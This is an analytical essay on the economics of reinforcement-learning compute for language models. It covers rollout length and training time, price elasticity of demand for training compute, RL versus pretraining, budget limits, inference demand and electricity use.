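An RL run has a minimum duration because the model has to finish its attempts, called rollouts, before it can learn from them. If a rollout is 200,000 tokens long and the model writes 100 tokens a second, the rollout takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. A run that needs 7,400 updates, each of which waits for a complete rollout, would then last about 171 days. A developer with twice as many chips could generate twice as many rollouts at once, but each would still take 33 minutes, so the run would be no shorter.

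Asynchronous training helps a lot. If the generators start a new batch every 250 seconds, eight batches are in progress at any time and one finishes roughly every four minutes. In the ideal case, where every rollout takes equally long and the trainers keep up, the run then takes 21 days. Here is how other changes would affect it:

| Rollout | Batches in progress | Time between updates | 7,400 updates |
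|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens at 100 a second | 1 | 33 minutes | 171 days |
| 200,000 tokens at 100 a second | 8 | 4 minutes | 21 days |
| 200,000 tokens at 200 a second | 8 | 2 minutes | 11 days |
| 1 million tokens at 100 a second | 8 | 21 minutes | 107 days |
| A three-hour task on a computer | 8 | 23 minutes | 116 days |

A lag of much more than eight updates makes the rollouts more stale. Khatri and colleagues found that lags of four and eight updates worked equally well, but their rollouts were far shorter.

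These totals are probably pessimistic, since many published runs have used only hundreds or a few thousand updates. Composer 2's steps took five to fifteen minutes each. At ten minutes a step, 7,400 steps would take 51 days.

The most direct remedy is to generate tokens faster, which a developer can do partly by using more chips. When a chip handles fewer rollouts at once, each rollout runs faster, but the chip produces fewer tokens in total, so each token costs more. Kourabi and Patel similarly note that harder tasks need more rollouts, and that running more of them slows each one down. Speculative decoding also speeds up each rollout. Faster generation doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for a program to compile or a website to load. If a rollout takes 2,000 seconds of writing and 1,000 seconds of waiting, doubling the writing speed makes the whole rollout only 1.5 times as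 fast.

Extra chips can also be used to run larger batches, which base each update on more evidence and so may reduce the number of updates needed. Khatri and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that this reduction stops fairly soon as batches grow. Assuming every rollout uses about the same compute, going from 512 to 768 rollouts per update cut the number of updates needed for half of the possible gain by about 40%. Going from 768 to 2,048 didn't cut it any further, although it did raise the highest performance the run was projected to reach. These are rough numbers from a handful of runs, but they give little reason to think that ten times as many chips could cut the number of updates by 90%.

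A developer can also get more out of each rollout. Cursor notes that when an attempt runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens, a final reward gives very little information about which step went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the mistake hardly affects the result. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculated the model's token probabilities with the hint in place. It then trained the model, on that turn only, to move towards those probabilities without the hint. This takes some extra compute but could reduce the number of long rollouts needed to correct a habit, though Cursor gives no figures for the saving.

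Training rollouts may not need to be as long as the tasks users later set. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models now keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. A developer could then train on attempts of 200,000 tokens and sell a model that works usefully for millions of tokens. But Tillman calls this a recent development that laboratories are still learning to use. It also doesn't help with skills a model can learn only from the outcome of a long project. If each rollout took a week, 7,400 updates would take almost 18 years, even with eight batches in progress at once.

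## Whether reinforcement learning keeps demand for training compute elastic

Growing RL compute tenfold can leave the total hardware needed for training almost unchanged or increase it nearly eightfold, depending on how much compute RL initially used relative to pretraining. In the example below, pretraining always takes 100 units of compute. A FLOP of RL occupies chips three times as long as a FLOP of pretraining, as it would if chips ran at 10% of peak speed in RL and 30% in pretraining.

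| RL compute | Total compute | Total GPU time | Growth in GPU time | Years of cheaper chips that would pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 103 | | |
| 10 | 110 | 130 | 1.3 times | 0.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 400 | 3.1 times | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 3,100 | 7.8 times | 5.1 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget could go from 1 to 10 units of RL after about seven months of chip improvements, but going from 100 to 1,000 would take five years. Past parity, no developer can long sustain OpenAI's pace from o1 to o3, when RL compute grew tenfold in four months, so Epoch AI expected growth in RL compute to slow to the growth rate of total training compute.

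Even a big increase in the final run may add little to a company's total. Denain and Wu put final runs at about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a run of 110 units belongs to a company that uses 1,100 units for research, growing RL from 10 to 100 raises the company's total by only 8%. (Larger RL runs probably need larger experiments too, so the real increase would be greater.)

Elasticity concerns only the extra purchases that a lower price causes. A developer might have taken all three steps at a constant price, simply because RL works, so these steps are not evidence of elastic demand.

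### A buyer who weighs value against cost

The following economic model does not estimate real demand. A developer buys C units of compute at price p per unit and uses them to train a reasoning model worth V(C) dollars. It buys until one more unit would add as much value as it costs, so V′(C) = p.

Suppose that value is logarithmic, V = k ln C, so that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of dollars. Another unit then adds k/C, and setting this equal to p gives

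C = k/p

The developer spends the same amount, p × C = k, whatever the price. If k is $100 million and the price of a unit falls from $1 to 50 cents, the developer still spends $100 million but gets twice as much compute. Log-linear value on its own therefore gives demand an elasticity of exactly 1, the boundary between elastic and inelastic demand.

Now add RL as a second logarithmic term:

V = a ln P + b ln R

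The developer again spends a on pretraining and b on RL, whatever the price of compute. With Ord's slopes of 3 to 1, a developer that used to spend $75 million on pretraining would add $25 million of RL, which is the 25% share that the simple rule gives. Its total spending rises by a third when RL becomes available and then stays there, so RL raises the level of demand without making it more elastic.

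For the elasticity to differ from 1, the value curve needs a different shape. If value grows as C to the power α, with α below 1, the elasticity is 1/(1 − α), which is always above 1. Close to a ceiling, the value still missing shrinks in proportion to 1/Cᴮ, where B is the steepness in Khatri and colleagues' saturating curve. The value of another unit then shrinks in proportion to 1/C¹⁺ᴮ, and the elasticity is 1/(1 + B). Here is what happens in each case when the price halves:

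| Value curve | Elasticity | Purchases | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, α = 0.5 | 2 | 4 times | doubles |
| Power, α = 0.25 | 1.33 | 2.5 times | up 26% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| Near a ceiling, B = 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 times | down 29% |
| Near a ceiling, B = 2 | 0.33 | 1.26 times | down 37% |

ScaleRL's fitted steepness was close to 2, so if value followed the pass rate, a developer near the ceiling of that recipe would buy only 26% more compute when the price halved.

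When the two stages contribute separately to value, the elasticity of total demand is the average of the two stages' elasticities, weighted by spending. If a developer spends 75% of its money on pretraining with an elasticity of 1, and 25% on RL near a ceiling with an elasticity of a third, its overall elasticity is 0.83. Adding RL can therefore make demand for training compute less elastic, even though the developer buys more compute.

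The result changes if the stages multiply each other's value. With V = PᵃRᵇ, the elasticity is 1/(1 − a − b), so if a and b are both a quarter, adding RL raises it from 1.33 to 2. The chess experiments provide some evidence for such an interaction, since RL's slope was steeper when the model had seen more pretraining tokens. But the chess law multiplies logarithms rather than powers, which raises the elasticity much less. If value were proportional to the square of ln C, the elasticity would be about 1.17 at a thousand times the compute where the logarithm is zero, and it would fall towards 1 as budgets grew.

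In practice, a developer may want far more compute than its investors will pay for. If its budget is fixed, it spends the whole budget at any price, so its elasticity of demand is 1 whatever the shape of its value curve. This holds until compute is so cheap that the last unit the budget could buy is no longer worth buying.

### If pretraining stops growing

RL is most interesting as a source of demand if pretraining stalls. Suppose the developer spending $75 million on pretraining and $25 million on RL runs out of useful text, so that pretraining stays at 75 million units of compute however cheap they become, while the value of RL remains logarithmic in the compute used for it.

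| Price per unit | Pretraining (million units) | RL (million units) | Total (million units) | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 75 | 25 | 100 | $100 million |
| $0.50 | 75 | 50 | 125 | $63 million |
| $0.25 | 75 | 100 | 175 | $44 million |
| $0.125 | 75 | 200 | 275 | $34 million |
| $0.0625 | 75 | 400 | 475 | $30 million |

Without RL, purchases would stay at 75 million units and the elasticity would be zero. With RL, the elasticity is 0.32 over the first halving of the price and 0.79 over the fourth, and it keeps approaching 1 as RL's share of the total grows. But spending falls by 70% over the four halvings, which take about seven years if compute per dollar grows 49% a year. In this example, RL sustains demand for FLOP but not for chips. To sustain both, its value would have to rise faster than logarithmically with compute.

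### What a point on a test is worth

It is hard to tell from RL curves whether reinforcement learning keeps demand for training compute elastic, because the curves show test scores, which nobody pays for directly. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job in 35% of attempts. At 95% it finishes 60%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Accuracy per step would flatten as it neared 100%, even as the customer's tool went from failing most of the time to mostly working.

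The error can also go the other way. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models it tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard the organization expects of employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. If a customer has to check everything a model does, a few more points on the index might add very little value. If the customer can stop checking once the model passes some level of reliability, most of the value arrives all at once at that level.

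Competition also affects how demand responds to price. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. GPT-4.5 was still an improvement over OpenAI's earlier models. A developer that thinks it has fallen behind a rival has reason to pay almost any plausible price for the next improvement, so its demand for compute would be strong but not very sensitive to price.

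A fixed ceiling is also an unrealistic assumption over several years. The developer near a ceiling with B = 2 buys 26% more compute when the price halves. If it also moves to harder tasks, on which the model needs twice as much compute to achieve half of its possible gain, its purchases rise by a further 59%, which doubles them in total and returns spending to its original level. To keep spending constant, the developer needs tasks whose compute requirement doubles each time the price halves, or every 1.7 years at Epoch's rate.

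That isn't a demanding pace. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, raising the rollout limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens multiplied the compute needed for half of the gain by 4.4, enough to offset two halvings of the price of compute. Better base models also raise the performance ceiling. Finding enough suitable tasks is probably harder, and their supply depends on more than compute.

When ceilings keep moving, demand for compute grows mostly because the whole demand curve shifts, since a developer would want harder tasks even if chips never got cheaper. The growth counts as a response to price only where cheaper compute makes the harder tasks worthwhile, as with the long rollouts, which are useful only at large budgets.

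### When RL replaces pretraining

So far, RL has been done in addition to pretraining, but it can also replace some pretraining, as it seems to have done for a while at OpenAI. According to Kourabi and Patel, the company's flagship models improved for 18 months through post-training and RL alone, using GPT-4o's base model.

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, partly because reasoning methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance, to a tenth by Epoch AI's rough estimate. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times more compute than the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Across the industry, most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the very largest runs grew fivefold a year, or 56-fold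 over the same period.

In the model's terms, RL worked like a large cut in the price of performance. A developer with very elastic demand for performance would have used the saving to train something much bigger. OpenAI trained something smaller, which at first seems to be evidence of inelastic demand.

OpenAI's smaller final training run is weak evidence that it had as much training compute as it wanted, because it couldn't easily have done otherwise at the time. Epoch AI argues that applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, more training tasks and above all more time, with rivals already ahead in coding. Kourabi and Patel add that OpenAI had problems with its pretraining, which it has since fixed. Serving costs may also have played a part, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose by an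 estimated $4 billion in the same period, far more than a smaller final run could have saved.

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's capabilities index by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but the index doesn't measure training compute. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

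### When RL adds to pretraining

Cursor, by contrast, built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's base model but is pretraining its next, larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

If Composer 2.5 took about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including Moonshot's pretraining, the new model will take around 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the figure for Grok 4. Cursor cites a million H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. Training the model on all of them would take about 15 days at 30% of peak speed, or 46 days at 10%.

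This clearly adds to demand for compute, because success with RL on someone else's base model led Cursor to start buying pretraining, which it had previously got for free. A fall in the price of compute is probably not the reason, though, since the plan became possible when Cursor gained a partner with one of the world's largest data centres.

The two cases can be reconciled. While RL compute is far below its best share of the budget, an extra dollar improves a model more in RL than in pretraining, so a developer has good reason to keep its old base model and spend the money on RL. That advantage disappears as RL approaches its best share, and a larger base model becomes worth paying for again. OpenAI may have been at the earlier point, which fits its later return to pretraining. Kourabi and Patel also report that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google got significant gains from larger pretraining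 runs while OpenAI was reusing GPT-4o. Substitution would then be a phase that ends near parity. However, two companies are weak evidence for a general rule, and a shortage of text or RL tasks could prevent the growth from returning.

### How much of recent growth comes from lower prices

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them about 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Growth in compute is growth in spending multiplied by growth in compute per dollar. The second factor must therefore have been about 1.4 a year, close to the 1.49 that Epoch measures for chips. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributes:

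| | Growth in compute per year | Growth in spending per year | Share from larger budgets | Share from lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, since 2020 | 5 times | 3.5 times | 78% | 22% |
| OpenAI, all uses, 2026 (projected) | 4 times | 3 times | 79% | 21% |
| AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 57% | 43% |

The figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The spending growth in the last row is inferred from the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar. It matches the recent growth in the big cloud companies' capital spending, which is roughly 70% a year.

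Larger budgets therefore account for more than three quarters of the growth in the largest training runs. But this accounting doesn't show what caused the growth. If demand is elastic, a lower price itself raises spending, so part of the growth in the "budget" column is an effect of price. At the other extreme, attributing the whole fivefold growth to chips getting 49% better value each year would imply an elasticity of about 4, higher than any in the model above.

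Chip prices haven't fallen smoothly, which allows a rough test. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024 and then rose quickly as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. The following comes from adding up Epoch's quarterly data on AI chip sales, in constant dollars:

| | Q1 2023 to Q2 2024 | Q2 2024 to Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly spending on chips | $3.8 billion to $26.9 billion | $26.9 billion to $60.1 billion |
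| Performance per dollar | up 6% | 2.4 times |
| Computing power bought per quarter | 7.6 times | 5.3 times |
| Elasticity if price explained everything | 33 | 1.9 |

Purchases grew faster when the price was nearly flat, which gives an absurd elasticity of 33. The growth came from a surge in demand that ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off in 2023. A similar shift could have distorted the 1.9 for the other period, so there is no good reason to trust that figure either. The data also cover chips for every purpose, not only training, and supply was short for much of the time. The data are consistent with an elasticity of 2, 1 or 0.5.

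Developers that buy new chips get more compute for their money each year, but the price of renting an H100 has risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October 2026. The two indices aren't directly comparable, but there's no sign that the rise has reversed.

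Even so, companies kept using more compute. SemiAnalysis describes demand for tokens as "relatively inelastic (for now)", because users of AI tools get back perhaps five to ten times what they pay. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the boom a classic Jevons paradox, since the cost of compute is plummeting while usage and total spending climb. The two descriptions are compatible because SemiAnalysis is looking at a few months of rising rents, and Axios at a longer fall in the cost of a given amount of compute. A Jevons paradox also requires the lower cost to cause the extra use. When rents and use rise together, something else is pushing demand up, in this case mostly coding agents and generated images and video.

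Both explanations are about the use of finished models. For training, a 38% increase in rent would reduce purchases of compute by 28% if value grows logarithmically with compute, and by 10% if value is near a ceiling with B = 2. No developer has published figures that would show which case is closer to the truth.

### Limits on budgets and training time

If budgets have driven most of the growth, they also determine how long it can last. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the big cloud companies will reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that spending was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

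The leading laboratories can outgrow the rest of the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in about two and a half years and over 80% in five. After that, their growth can't exceed the industry's for long, and continuing to quadruple each year would require capital spending to more than double annually. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

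Training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI attributes roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to this. It expects runs to reach nine months by around 2027, the longest that makes economic sense. For training compute to grow fivefold a year, the computing power used at once must grow 3.6-fold while runs are lengthening at this rate, and fivefold once they stop. To stay on the trend, a developer would then have to add chips even faster than now, just as they become harder to finance.

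A developer at the limit of its budget fits the model's fixed-budget case. As chips got cheaper, it would buy proportionally more training compute, about 49% more a year at the recent rate, to be divided between RL and pretraining. Its elasticity of demand would be 1, but because of the limit its investors put on spending rather than anything about RL.

### Compute for running models

Training also competes with inference for chips. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for inference or final training runs. Since then, the use of finished models has grown enormously, and a chip that serves customers earns money immediately.

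This changes what training costs a developer that can't get more chips. Suppose it pays $2 an hour for a GPU that could earn $3 by answering customers' questions. An hour of RL on that GPU costs the developer the $3 in revenue it gives up, rather than the $2 rent. If the value of training grows with the logarithm of compute, the developer would do a third less training than at $2. Anthropic's accounts suggest that compute is scarce. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.4 billion a year earlier, and it blamed a lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute, according to Sacra.

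RL also adds to demand for inference compute, because models trained with it write much longer answers, as Ord pointed out. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, has 42 billion active parameters, and its RL cost $2.6 million. If RL makes its answers 10,000 tokens longer, each answer takes an extra 8.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That is eight and a half seconds on an H100 running at 10% of peak speed, which costs about half a cent at $2 an hour. After roughly 550 million such answers, the extra inference has cost more than the RL did. A service that gives 10 million answers a day would reach that total in under two months, while a laboratory's internal research model might never reach it.

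RL can also reduce the compute needed for a task if it lets a smaller model replace a larger one, or if later models learn to reach the same result in fewer tokens. Even so, *The Price of Progress* found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from using more costly models. Customers seem to spend at least some of the savings on harder work. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives a small example from Vercel, a company that provides tools for web developers. In Vercel's July data, token use rose 59% and spending rose 37%, so the average price per token fell by about 14%. The lower price almost certainly wasn't the only cause of the increase in token use, but if it were, the elasticity would be about 3.

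Training and inference are also getting harder to distinguish. Epoch AI reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. Running these agents is technically inference, but its purpose is to develop the next model.

Hardware is also shifting towards inference. Over the past year, capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6, according to an Epoch index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Generating rollouts is the same kind of work as running an agent, and memory often limits both. The new chips should therefore have made RL cheaper relative to pretraining, by up to a factor of 1.8 for rollout generation. If value grows with the logarithm of RL compute, a developer would spend the same amount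 on RL and buy more compute with it.

### Total hardware and electricity

Demand for training compute could be inelastic even if total demand for chips isn't. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on training with an elasticity of a third and $50 million on inference with an elasticity of 1.5 (both elasticities and budgets are invented), and the price of compute halves. The developer buys 26% more training compute, and its spending on training falls to $31 million. It buys 2.8 times as much inference compute, and its spending on inference rises to $71 million. Its total spending is still about $100 million, so if the new chips cost as much as the old ones, it has about as many chips as before, but about a third of those that were used for training now serve customers.

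Electricity use depends more on the number and type of chips than on FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI show both:

| End of year | Power capacity | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 2.0 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 1.5 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 1.1 kW |

OpenAI's computing power grew seventeenfold in two years, and its power capacity grew nearly tenfold. Outside forecasts put its power capacity growing another 2.5 to 3 times in 2026, about as fast as its planned spending on compute. If electricity use keeps tracking spending this closely, an elasticity of 1 would keep power use roughly flat as chips improve, even as the developer buys more FLOP. Power use would rise only if demand were elastic or budgets grew. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's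 power use, according to Epoch AI. Moving a chip from RL to inference does little to reduce power use, since the chip keeps running.
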